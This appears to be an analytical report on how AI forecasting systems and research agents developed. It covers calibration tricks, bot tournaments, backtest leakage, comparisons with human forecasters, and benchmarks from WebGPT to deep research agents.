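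Others found little or no benefit. Halawi's finished system was already well calibrated (events it put at 70% happened about 70% of the time), and standard corrections did not improve it. Murphy saw small gains with the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 but no clear gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Several bot makers told Metaculus that they had tried and dropped such corrections, and one found Claude Opus 4.6 overconfident. Stretching an overconfident model's forecasts makes them worse, so builders have to recheck the correction whenever they change models.

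Capping extreme forecasts is a cruder correction. Murphy's system never submits a forecast below 2% or above 98%, and Aitchison and colleagues limit theirs to between 5% and 95%. Caps matter most under logarithmic scores such as Metaculus's peer score. A bot that gives 99.9% instead of 98% gains about 2 points if it is right and loses about 300 if it is wrong, so the cap improves its expected score if it is wrong on such questions more than about once in 160. Misreading questions or mistaking old news stories for new ones could easily cause errors that often.

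### What bot makers report

An ablation changes one part of a system and leaves the rest alone, whereas Metaculus's surveys compare whole bots that differ in their models, budgets and makers' skill all at once. In the survey after the fall 2025 tournament, which 39 makers answered, several habits seemed to accompany higher scores. Most of that pattern disappeared in the spring 2026 survey of 48 makers. The table gives correlations with tournament scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

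| Feature | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of research sources | +0.42 | +0.19 |
| Caps on extreme forecasts | +0.48 (prize winners only) | −0.03 |
| Explicit base rates | +0.38 (prize winners only) | +0.02 |
| Hours of development | +0.08 | +0.32 |

In spring, Metaculus tested 33 features and four passed the usual test of significance, compared with the one or two expected by chance. None of the four remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The strongest, at +0.42, was the use of GPT-5.4 for the final forecast. The sample is also skewed toward prize winners, because they had to fill in the survey and other makers could choose whether to.

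Averaging several forecasts had a correlation of −0.19 in spring, although it helped in every ablation described above. The ablations are better evidence, because the survey can't separate the effect of averaging from the quality of the model. A maker who ticks "aggregates multiple forecasts" may be averaging five runs of a poor model.

The surveys are more useful as a record of what builders tried. Wilson and Bash of Metaculus concluded in early 2025 that the model mattered most and that prompts and infrastructure brought only marginal gains. But most participants had avoided o1, the OpenAI model behind that tournament's winning bot, because it was expensive, so nobody had tested a good scaffold on the best model. By the fall, 34 of the 39 bot makers used a frontier model. Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* concluded that scaffolds made a much larger difference once everyone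 had good models.

Many additions did not improve forecasts or made them worse. One prize winner called the use of multiple personas a mistake, and Metaculus found little or no improvement from personas in an experiment with 30 questions. Prompts with "Bayesian" in their titles did worse than others in two rounds of Metaculus's prompt tests. These samples are small, but Murphy's experiment had a similar result. He had a model rate how typical each search result would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not, then combined the ratings with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. On 80 questions, the best version of this method had a Brier score of about 0.117 (lower is better). When the model revised its own probability after each search instead, the score was about 0.088.

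In Metaculus' *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers spring 2026*, one bot maker describes starting with 13 roles, including proponents, opponents and domain analysts, and cutting them to two models because the others added cost without a matching gain in accuracy. Another placed 20th in the fall with a simple bot, then fell to about 63rd after adding extremizing, crowd forecasts and a rule against forecasting without enough research. This maker had not tested the additions separately, so any of them could have caused the drop.

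### When the answers leak

Builders usually test such changes in a backtest. They have the model forecast questions that have already been resolved, as of a past date, and withhold all later information. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes a backtest that scores a change on 1,907 questions within hours, whereas a live tournament takes months to score a few hundred. But a backtest measures forecasting only if the answers stay hidden from the model, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) identifies several ways they can leak.

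Testing a model only on questions that have already resolved can reveal the answers. Suppose a researcher in 2025 reuses a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question can already be scored in 2025, the answer must be "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi's data had resolved early in a way that made forecasting unnecessary. Every version of Halawi's system answered the same questions, so this probably doesn't explain the gain from news retrieval.

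Search engines are a greater danger to tests of retrieval because websites update old pages without changing the date, and today's rankings reflect what later became important. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only results from before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, though it wasn't world-famous until the COVID-19 pandemic. Models' training data may also include events from after their official cut-off. Because many test questions come from forecasting sites, a model may find the human forecasts and copy them, which makes a comparison with humans circular.

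These problems undermined an early claim that a model could forecast as well as the human crowd. In 2024, Phan and colleagues reported a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the crowd. Metaculus notes that the system beat the crowd only after Platt scaling (it scored 0.0999 without it), and that the crowd's forecasts were not scaled. Faulty dates may also have let later articles into the search results, and Halawi found that the performance did not carry over to other questions. *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents* cites the system's method as a documented case of leakage.

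Alur and colleagues were more careful about their claim that their system scored 0.1076 against 0.1110 for superforecasters. They checked 502 search results by hand and estimated that 1.65% of all results leaked information from after the forecast date. Replacing the system's forecast with 50% on every question with many suspicious results changed its score by less than 0.001. Leakage is therefore unlikely to explain much of the result, but the system's lead is only 0.0034, and they describe the two scores as statistically indistinguishable. Their live test against market prices had 64 questions, too few to show a difference there either. Metaculus judged theirs the best of the parity claims but did not accept it as conclusive, because human professionals were still ahead in Metaculus's live comparisons at the time.

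Newer backtests have stronger protection against leakage. Murphy filters searches by date, has another model look for leaks, cuts off data series at the forecast date and blocks sites that would give the answer. A later check still flagged 1.5% of the search results. FutureSearch gives its agents a frozen copy of tens of thousands of web pages for each question, and still relies on live tournaments for the final evaluation. Each full test costs about $2,000. Leakage makes old models look capable of forecasts they could not have made, so the application lag seems to start earlier than it did.

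### What the models of 2023 could support

Most of the scaffold could have been built in 2023. Halawi's team used models from that year to write queries, filter and summarise news, and produce forecasts to average. Caps and Platt scaling are arithmetic on a model's output and would have worked with any model whose errors followed a steady pattern. Mixed ensembles were possible too. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) collected forecasts from twelve models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, on questions from a Metaculus tournament that began in October 2023. Aitchison and colleagues say the combined forecasts matched those of about 900 people, though Metaculus reports that critics have questioned how the study guarded against leakage.

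Halawi's paper came out in February 2024, eleven months after GPT-4's release and three months after the release of the version it used as its main forecaster. That delay was a real lag for a forecaster nearly as accurate as the human crowd, and better software could have shortened it.

The evidence that agentic search would have helped in 2023 is much weaker. No published test has run the AIA Forecaster's scaffold on GPT-4, and results with newer models suggest that agentic additions that help one model do not reliably help another. Murphy had models keep a structured summary of the evidence as they searched, which clearly helped Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash but not GPT-5.4. When FutureSearch moved two models from its own scaffold to their developers' scaffolds with the same prompts, GPT-5.5 improved while Claude Opus 4.8 stayed the same or got worse. The short time horizon that METR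 measured for GPT-4 also suggests that a long chain of searches, each depending on the last, would often have gone wrong.

Better models also forecast better before anything was added to them. On one set of ForecastBench questions, where lower scores are better, the best language-model system from the benchmark's original 2024 results scored 0.133. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, scored 0.122 without any of the AIA Forecaster's additions. Those additions lowered the score to 0.108. Builders could have added averaging and rescaling to the older models too, but the improvement from 0.133 to 0.122 required o3 or a similar model.

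## How far ahead of the bare model does a good forecasting system run?

The benefit of a scaffold can also be expressed in time. If a scaffolded system forecasts as well today as newer models will in nine months with only a simple prompt, its scaffold lead is nine months. Metaculus arrived at that figure from two measurements. In its fall 2025 bot tournament, the top five scaffolded bots running GPT-5 beat a simple GPT-5 bot by 5 to 11 peer-score points per question. Meanwhile, the best models with a simple prompt were improving by about 0.9 points a month. Dividing the gap by the monthly improvement gives the lead:

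5 / 0.9 ≈ 5.6 months, and 11 / 0.9 ≈ 12.2 months

The midpoint, 8 points, comes to 8.9 months, but a range of about 6 to 12 months describes the evidence better.

### What the nine months assume

The baseline was a set of simple bots run by Metaculus, which search for news, run a prompt of about 30 lines five times and submit a combination of the five forecasts. Nine months is thus the lead of an elaborate scaffold over a modest one, and the lead over a bare model with no access to news would be longer. On questions about last week's events, that gap might never close, because even a newer model would have no information about them.

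The gap of 5 to 11 points is also based on the best bots, which Metaculus chose after the results were known, so some of it was probably luck. The best simple bot placed 14th of 134 in that tournament. Most bots with other scaffolds did worse than a short prompt on a good model, so a typical builder can't expect a nine-month lead.

The two measurements use different scales, though Metaculus calls them "roughly comparable". The gap is measured in tournament peer scores, while the monthly improvement comes from Metaculus's model leaderboard, which rates models by how they did against each other on shared questions, with GPT-4o set at 0. The calculation also assumes that models improve at a constant rate.

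A model's settings can matter as much as the scaffold. Among the simple bots in spring 2026, GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 when set to reason at length and 4.6 at its standard setting. At 0.9 points a month, that difference equals more than seven months of progress. All eight models that Metaculus tested this way did better with more reasoning. But on the leaderboard in Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, which covers more questions, the two versions of GPT-5.1 were only 2.3 points apart, and GPT-5 gained nothing from the higher setting.

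Scott Alexander has given two other estimates. In early July 2026, his Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* put ordinary chatbots 9 to 12 months behind specialised forecasters. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) put ChatGPT and Claude "only about six months behind". Alexander doesn't show how he reached the later figure, but it is compatible with Metaculus's data, since six months at 0.9 points a month is 5.4 points.

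If the lead did shrink between July and November, it may be because models improved faster, even if scaffolds were as useful as before. A scaffold that adds 8 points is nine months ahead when models gain 0.9 points a month, but only six months ahead when they gain 1.33. Ordinary chatbots may also have started doing some of what scaffolds used to add, such as repeated searching.

### Professional forecasters against bots

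Metaculus runs a contest between a team of bots and a team of very good human forecasters. The human team has ten Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their record and for explaining their reasoning clearly. In spring 2026 both teams answered the same 99 scored questions, about topics such as Tesla's deliveries and the price of petrol. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half and could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten bots for the team by their scores on 198 other questions, so a bot could not get onto the team through luck on the 99 it shared with the Pros.

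For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The head-to-head score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the actual outcome. If the Pros give 80% to an event that happens and the bots give 70%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7/0.8), or about −13. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
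|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Includes zero (p = 0.935) |

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. By summer 2026 the difference was 0.3%.

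The intervals around the early scores are so wide that the true gap could have been about −15 in all four seasons, even though the scores seem to show bots getting worse. The questions also changed. The 2024 seasons had only yes-or-no questions, and in 2025 Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions, on which the Pros' lead tended to be larger. The bots later improved even on yes-or-no questions alone, from −14.8 in the second quarter of 2025 to −2.51 in spring 2026, according to Metaculus.

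The Pros have never lost a season to the bots. In spring they did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. Nine of the ten Pros individually beat every bot that season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that only four did in summer. In both seasons, the sample was too small to show that the Pros were really better or that the teams were equal. Metaculus notes that Pros also use language models, so the comparison isn't between bots and unaided humans.

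### Why the simple bots fell behind

For most of the bot tournament's history, one of Metaculus's simple bots finished near the top. These bots placed 4th and 6th in the two 2024 seasons, 1st in the first quarter of 2025 and 2nd in the second. In fall 2025 the best of them came 14th, although a version with agentic search came 10th. In spring 2026, for the first time, none reached the top ten, and the best placed 18th.

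Before fall 2025, many bot makers had built their scaffolds on weaker models, so the early results don't mean that scaffolds were useless. Metaculus also thinks that models have become better at using scaffolds.

The best simple bot dropped from 14th to 18th, but the field grew from 134 bots to 173, so both places are just outside the top 10%. The larger drop came between the second quarter of 2025, when the best simple bot was 2nd of 96, and that fall. The spring comparison also favoured the scaffolded bots because their makers could switch to newer models during the season. Nine of the ten highest-placed makers who answered Metaculus's survey used GPT-5.4. The best simple bot used GPT-5.1 throughout, so part of its deficit was due to an older model.

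The contest provides a rough check on the nine-month estimate. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model on the model leaderboard among those released by the end of 2025, scored 19.5 with a simple prompt, against 36 for the Pros. At 0.9 points a month, models with simple prompts would close that gap 18 months after Opus 4.5's release in November 2025, which is near Metaculus's own projection that simple bots will overtake the Pros around June 2027. A nine-month lead would bring scaffolded bots level with the Pros around September 2026, but the bot team had almost drawn level in the season that ended in April.

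Combining ten bots explains some of this, since the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros in spring, about three points worse than the team. The rest could come from newer models, differences between the two scales, or a scaffold lead of more than nine months. Several people in the field told Alexander in the summer that nine months was too low. There is therefore little reason to narrow the range of 6 to 12 months from either end.

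### The claim of parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, FRI reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. For Cassi the p-value was 0.41, so if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a result at least as favourable to one side 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16.

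By May, AI systems had matched the superforecasters on the half of the benchmark's questions that come from data series. Cassi's system then became the first AI system to rank above them on the other half, the market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. FRI considers this significant because market questions often require judgement about one-off events, whereas language models have an advantage in looking up data and calculating base rates.

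In October 2025, FRI projected parity for November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The result came about four months before the central estimate.

FRI cautioned that the superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison rests on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. It also noted that the results may shift as more questions resolve and that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially. The evidence therefore fits parity better than an AI lead.

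### What the critics say

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* treats the old baseline as a bigger problem. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but it also knows how its forecasters work. It objects that FRI compared AI systems that kept improving with forecasts that people had made largely alone in July 2024 and hardly updated. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and Good Judgment cites randomised trials in which teams beat individuals.

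This is a good objection to calling the AI systems equal to superforecasters at their best. It is a weaker objection to the Metaculus contest, where the Pros forecast the same questions as the bots in the same week and can talk to one another. Good Judgment cites that contest in its favour, quoting Metaculus's statement, which covered the seasons up to mid-2025, that Pros had led every season "by a large margin".

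The extrapolation compares the superforecasters with Cassi's system by how much each beat the market. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recalculated the scores from FRI's data. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have since resolved, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, so the superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220 on a different, later set of questions. Comparing the two margins assumes that the market was equally hard to beat in both periods.

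Dominus tested one way this could fail. The average forecaster does better relative to the market when the price is near 50%, so a set with many such questions would make whoever answered it look better. Adjusting for the mix of questions changed the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006. That doesn't rule out that market prices have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because AI systems now trade in these markets. If they have, Cassi's margin is harder to achieve than the superforecasters' was.

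Good Judgment's other main objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench puts a recent price in the prompt for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. According to Dominus' figures, FRI's own simple models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and higher is better. They would have scored 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was significantly more accurate after correction for the number of tests.

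Copying can't fully explain Cassi's result, however. Its system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, and both had been given the market price. Submitting the latest price on the day of the forecast would have scored only about 72.3. Tested alone, Cassi's advantage over the price is significant (p = 0.004), and so is the superforecasters' (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that testing each alone is fair because FRI and Good Judgment had singled out these two forecasters before the analysis. The objection about copying does apply to most of the other entries, whose scores would fall sharply on a question that has no market.

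One example of such dependence comes from the Financial Times, which backtested an AI system on US Federal Reserve decisions since November 2024, according to a summary by Good Judgment. The system matched the market but did not beat it, and for one meeting it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", according to its written rationale. Superforecasters did beat the market. The Fed makes eight scheduled decisions a year, so the test covers little more than a dozen closely related events.

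FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026 that would replace the 2024 baseline, but no result seems to have appeared by early December. In mid-November, Alexander, who had recently spoken to people at FRI, still cited the July result as evidence that AI forecasters equal top humans.

Other recent comparisons also put the two close together. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open tournament of about fifty questions, humans took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. A simple bot running Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd out of 1,130, far behind Preseen's, though luck plays a large part in a single tournament of this size. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that by August bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen, but had written a year earlier that language models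 couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

AI forecasters that match the best humans can also make the same mistakes. Alexander notes that in the summer, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics in 2026. AI solved one that November.

### Products that people can buy

Few of these systems are open to people outside the companies that built them. In early July 2026, FutureSearch's was the only AI superforecaster Alexander knew to be publicly available. New users received $20 of free credit without entering a credit card. Preseen had a closed beta with a waiting list. By November, Alexander had named FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic as companies that offered forecasts, including answers to conditional questions.

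Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It answered 7% after five minutes, citing 212 sources, and cost $8 in credits. Alexander estimates that a team of human superforecasters would take weeks and charge thousands of dollars. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and one human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on the interpretation of the question. Nobody can score these answers before 2040.

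The $8 is well above what some competitive bots cost to run. In the fall 2025 tournament, the 15 highest-placed prize winners spent about $1.40 per question. Programmers can also run their own forecaster. Metaculus publishes a template bot that takes under an hour to set up, although more complex bots now beat it. Everyone else can ask an ordinary chatbot for a probability and get the accuracy that specialised systems had several months earlier.

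Some companies may have had good private forecasting systems well before they released one to the public. A start-up founder told Alexander that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, so the trading would have begun in late 2025. If the account is right, the company had a strong reason to keep the system private, because selling its forecasts would have helped other traders remove the mispricings it profited from.

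### How long was the build lag?

The build lag depends on how accurate the product had to be. Suppose users needed forecasts about as good as those of the best humans. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 13.7 on the leaderboard's scale with a simple prompt. Even with an extra 11 points from a scaffold, it would have fallen well short of the Pros' 36. The models of early 2026 were good enough, at least when makers combined several bots. FutureSearch's product was open by early July, and its bot's average score in the spring tournament would have put it in the top five if it had answered more questions. So the build lag for this standard was at most about eleven months, counting from GPT-5, and more likely three to six, counting from the spring season.

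A product somewhat less accurate than the human crowd could have come much earlier. Halawi's team built a research system with that level of accuracy using models available in November 2023, 32 months before July 2026. The lag was at most 32 months, since a weaker public product may have opened in between. That limit is still much longer than the lag for the best forecasts. Over that period, the field lacked a product that people could use without a programmer's help, and Metaculus now describes the field's bottleneck as "product, not accuracy".

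New features can go on sale well before there is evidence that they work. Alexander sent FutureSearch a draft of his July post, and before he published it the company had added forecasts of what an action would cause, rather than what tends to accompany it. In November he wrote that FRI had tested conditional questions about a year earlier and found AI systems significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. FRI was still working on a better benchmark, with results expected in a few months.

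## Why did AI research assistants take years to become research agents?

In December 2021, OpenAI described a version of GPT-3 that searched the web, read pages and answered questions with references. About 38 months later, in February 2025, OpenAI released deep research, which can search for half an hour and then write a long report. A research report has no single right answer to score it against, so it is harder to tell when models became good enough at research than at forecasting. The best evidence comes from comparisons with human experts and from questions that take a lot of searching but have short answers.

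### A browser for GPT-3

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. At each step, the model received the question and part of the current page, and replied with a command, such as to search Bing, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. When it had collected enough quotations, it wrote an answer from them. GPT-3 had not been trained to use these commands, so OpenAI trained it to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations that contractors recorded in the same browser. OpenAI also trained a second model to predict which answers people preferred, as it later did for ChatGPT. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one the second model rated highest.

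Judges preferred these answers to the contractors' own 56% of the time, and to the most popular answer on Reddit 69% of the time. Nearly all the questions came from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, where someone might ask why certain words count as rude. Answering them is much easier than reviewing a scientific literature, and the answers were only about a paragraph long. On less familiar questions, which tested common misconceptions, the model sometimes quoted very unreliable sources, and one of its answers was that a wish can come true "by the power of thought".

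Nakano and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and is trained to repeat what scored well. This helped less than picking the best of 64 answers, and combining the two methods was hardly better than picking the best answer alone. OpenAI published sample answers but did not turn the system into a product.

Meta trained Galactica on a curated collection of scientific knowledge so that researchers could get what they needed from the model itself, without searching. *Galactica* (2022) reports that the model scored 68.2% on a test of equations, against 49.0% for the latest GPT-3. Meta opened a public demo in November 2022 and withdrew it the same month. Galactica wrote from memory and couldn't show the passage a claim came from, so its high test scores did not make it a usable research assistant.

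### Retrieve, rank and summarise

Another design leaves the knowledge in the papers. Software finds relevant passages, and a language model writes an answer from them. Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, describe an elaborate version:

1. The software splits 45 million open-access papers into blocks of 250 words and converts each block into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
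2. It converts the user's question in the same way and retrieves the 100 closest blocks. It adds papers from a keyword search and a web search.
3. A ranking model reads each passage alongside the question and scores its relevance. The software keeps the best passages, with at most three from any paper.
4. A language model drafts an answer with citations, then writes up to three comments on its own draft. If a comment points out something missing, the software searches again.
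5. The model revises the answer after each comment and finally checks that every claim that needs a citation has one.

Programmers fixed the order of these steps in advance. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes PaperQA2, a system from the non-profit FutureHouse that leaves more of the order to the model. It has tools to search for papers, follow citations, gather evidence and write an answer, and it can go back to searching if it has found too little. To gather evidence, the software retrieves the 30 closest passages, and a language model summarises each one in light of the question and scores its relevance. According to Skarlinski and colleagues, Elicit, a commercial product for searching the scientific literature, did not summarise passages this way in mid-2024 and passed on the retrieved text largely unchanged.

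PaperQA2 was significantly less accurate when its steps ran in a fixed order. But even the full system averaged only 1.26 searches per question, so it was far from an agent that works through hundreds of web pages.

### How these systems compared with experts

PaperQA2's main test had 248 multiple-choice questions, each about a detail in the body of a recent paper that its abstract did not mention. Nine people who had or were studying for a PhD in biology or a related science each answered some of them. They had about a week, could use any online tool and were paid $3 to $12 per question to encourage correct answers. When PaperQA2 gave an answer, it was correct 85.2% of the time, against 73.8% for the humans. Over all the questions, including those left unanswered, PaperQA2 got 66.0% right and the humans got 67.7%, not a significant difference. PaperQA2 made fewer errors because it declined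 more often, on about 22% of questions, compared with about 8% implied by the human scores.

Skarlinski and colleagues also had the system write 240 articles about human genes, at about $4.50 and eight minutes each. Experts graded 375 statements from these and from the matching Wikipedia articles without knowing which was which. The cited sources did not support 13.5% of the system's statements and 24.9% of Wikipedia's. The system did worse at deciding whether published evidence contradicted a claim. Experts agreed with it on 60.4% of claims, compared with 75.5% with one another, and the team suspected the system was overconfident.

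Sixteen scientists compared OpenScholar's answers with 108 written by PhD students and postdoctoral researchers, who spent about an hour on each. The scientists preferred OpenScholar's answers over the human ones 70% of the time when it ran on GPT-4o and 51% of the time when it ran on a much smaller model. They preferred GPT-4o's answers only about 31% of the time when it ran without the scaffold, so here the scaffold made a large difference to a model that was already available.

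Length may explain part of that preference. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* reports that the two versions of OpenScholar wrote 1,447 and 706 words on average, while the humans wrote 424. The OpenScholar paper mainly attributes the preference to the system's greater breadth and depth. This helps readers who want a thorough review, but people with more than an hour might have matched it. The paper, published in Nature in 2026, still cautions that such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature, according to Nature Asia (2026).

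PaperQA2 also provides a rare test of older models in a newer scaffold. With GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 3 70B writing the summaries, the system was less accurate than with no summaries at all. GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, ten months before the paper, did significantly better in that role than any other model the team tried. A builder who had thought of the same design at the start of 2023 would probably have had disappointing results.

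### Plan, search, read and revise

Google was the first of the two companies to sell a research agent, on 11 December 2024. Citron (2024) explains in *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini* that the user enters a question and the system writes a research plan, which the user can change or approve. The system then searches, reads what it finds and starts new searches based on what it learns. After several minutes, it writes a report with links to its sources. The product ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had announced in February 2024. Citron credits a new agentic system, the model's reasoning and its ability to take in a million tokens at once, and does not mention special training for research.

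OpenAI trained a model specifically for its deep research agent. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the agent runs on a version of o3, a then-unreleased reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before answering. Through reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks, the model learned to plan a search, backtrack and change course when it found something unexpected. The agent works for 5 to 30 minutes and may use hundreds of sources. It needed so much computation that OpenAI at first offered it only to Pro subscribers, with a limit of 100 queries a month.

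Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, who led the product, explained the choice in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*. Tobin had earlier worked at a start-up that built agents from a diagram of steps, with a language model making the decisions at some of them. Such agents were quick to prototype but broke down in real use, because nobody could anticipate every situation and the models hadn't been trained to make those decisions. Fulford doubted that anyone could write a program as flexible as what a model learns through training. Both had a product to promote, but published experiments with open models support their claims.

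*DeepDive* (Lu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes how to train a model in this way. The team first creates questions that are hard to research but easy to mark. Their software follows a chain of five to nine links through a database of facts and takes a detail from the last item as the answer. A language model then makes the clues vaguer, for example by replacing a date with a range of years. The team discards any question that GPT-4o can answer with basic search tools within four attempts.

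The model first learns to imitate 858 successful searches by a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet. In the reinforcement learning that follows, it attempts each question 16 times and decides at every step whether to search, open a page or answer. An attempt earns

reward = 1 if the answer is correct (otherwise 0) − 0.1 × similarity of its search queries

provided that every step is in the right format. The similarity runs from 0, when no two queries share a word, to 1, when all are identical. Training then makes the choices in the more successful attempts more likely. WebGPT's reinforcement learning had relied on a prediction of what people would like, whereas this method rewards the model for finding the right answer.

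### Was the ability already there?

BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in 2025, has 1,266 questions of this kind. One asks for a fictional character who sometimes addresses the audience, received help from ascetics and had a television show with fewer than 50 episodes. Lu and colleagues collected or measured these scores:

| Model | Without browsing | With browsing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 1.9% |
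| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, with reasoning | 2.6% | 14.7% |
| QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| QwQ-32B after imitation training | – | 9.5% |
| QwQ-32B after reinforcement learning as well | – | 15.3% |
| OpenAI's deep research | – | 51.5% |

Browsing raised GPT-4o's score by one point, and OpenAI's trained agent scored about 50 points higher. The results for QwQ-32B are more informative because they compare the same model before and after training. Browsing tools alone did not help it at all. Training taught it to keep searching, and on a sample of the questions its use of the tools rose from 1.5 times per question to 36. The gain from training also depended on the model. Reinforcement learning raised the score of a smaller model, with 9 billion parameters, only from 5.6% to 6.3%.

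However, the comparison between GPT-4o and OpenAI's agent exaggerates the effect of browsing training. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the question writers first confirmed that ChatGPT could not answer the questions, with or without browsing. GPT-4o was therefore bound to score low. The writers also checked the questions against an early version of deep research, but OpenAI kept improving that system.

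Some of the agent's advantage over GPT-4o came from general training in reasoning rather than training in browsing. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o1 scored 9.9% without browsing, five times what GPT-4o scored with browsing. The agent also used a great deal of computation, and it scored only about 10% when it used much less.

A scaffold can replace some of the special training if the model reasons well. *BrowseMaster* (2025) built one around the 2025 reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and scored about 30% on a sample of 200 BrowseComp questions. DeepSeek-R1 had scored 2.0% without browsing in Lu and colleagues' table. This is good evidence that a model can do such research without being trained for browsing. But it doesn't lengthen the lag, because DeepSeek-R1 came out only about two weeks before OpenAI's product.

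WebGPT and PaperQA2 succeeded earlier because they needed far fewer steps. A question such as why a word is rude can be answered well from two or three pages, and PaperQA2 usually found the right paper with one search. Models could already summarise a passage, and Nakano and colleagues noted in 2021 that GPT-3 could do so without extra training. But these models could not yet carry out long chains of searches.

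### How good are the reports in 2026?

Models have since become much better at finding obscure facts. *SearchArt* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 84.4% on BrowseComp, and *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) lists it at 90.1%. Scores are lower on *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), which uses recent facts that models can't have memorised. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 46.2% of the English questions correctly. These questions may be harder, so the difference doesn't show how much models relied on memory in BrowseComp.

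Finding facts is only part of writing a report, but the two skills seem to be related. *SearchArt* trained a model to search, and the model's score on a benchmark of complete reports also rose by 7.85 points, or about 18%.

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a subject such reports cover. It has 144 research tasks built from Wikipedia, each with a hidden list of about 300 relationships that a thorough report might mention. The overall score is the square root of the product of two scores, one for how many parts of the subject a report covers and one for how far it follows each part. Claude Opus 5 with ordinary web search came first of 16 systems with 57.0%. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, a specialised agent from 2025, scored 49.5%, and its newer general model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.8%. A good report can leave out much of what Wikipedia links to a subject, so a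 score of 57% doesn't mean a report is poor. The ranking is more useful because it shows that general models with a search tool now do about as well as the specialised agent, or better.

Research agents are still weak on accuracy. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a test on 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity, an AI search product, in which the best system scored 68% for factual accuracy and 65% for the quality of its citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examined reports from 14 models and found that their links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but that their factual claims were less reliable. Accuracy fell as the models searched more, so the long searches that define a research agent can make its reports less accurate. Users still have to check the reports for invented references and unsupported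 claims.

A tougher standard is whether a model can replace a colleague. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on actual work tasks at Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

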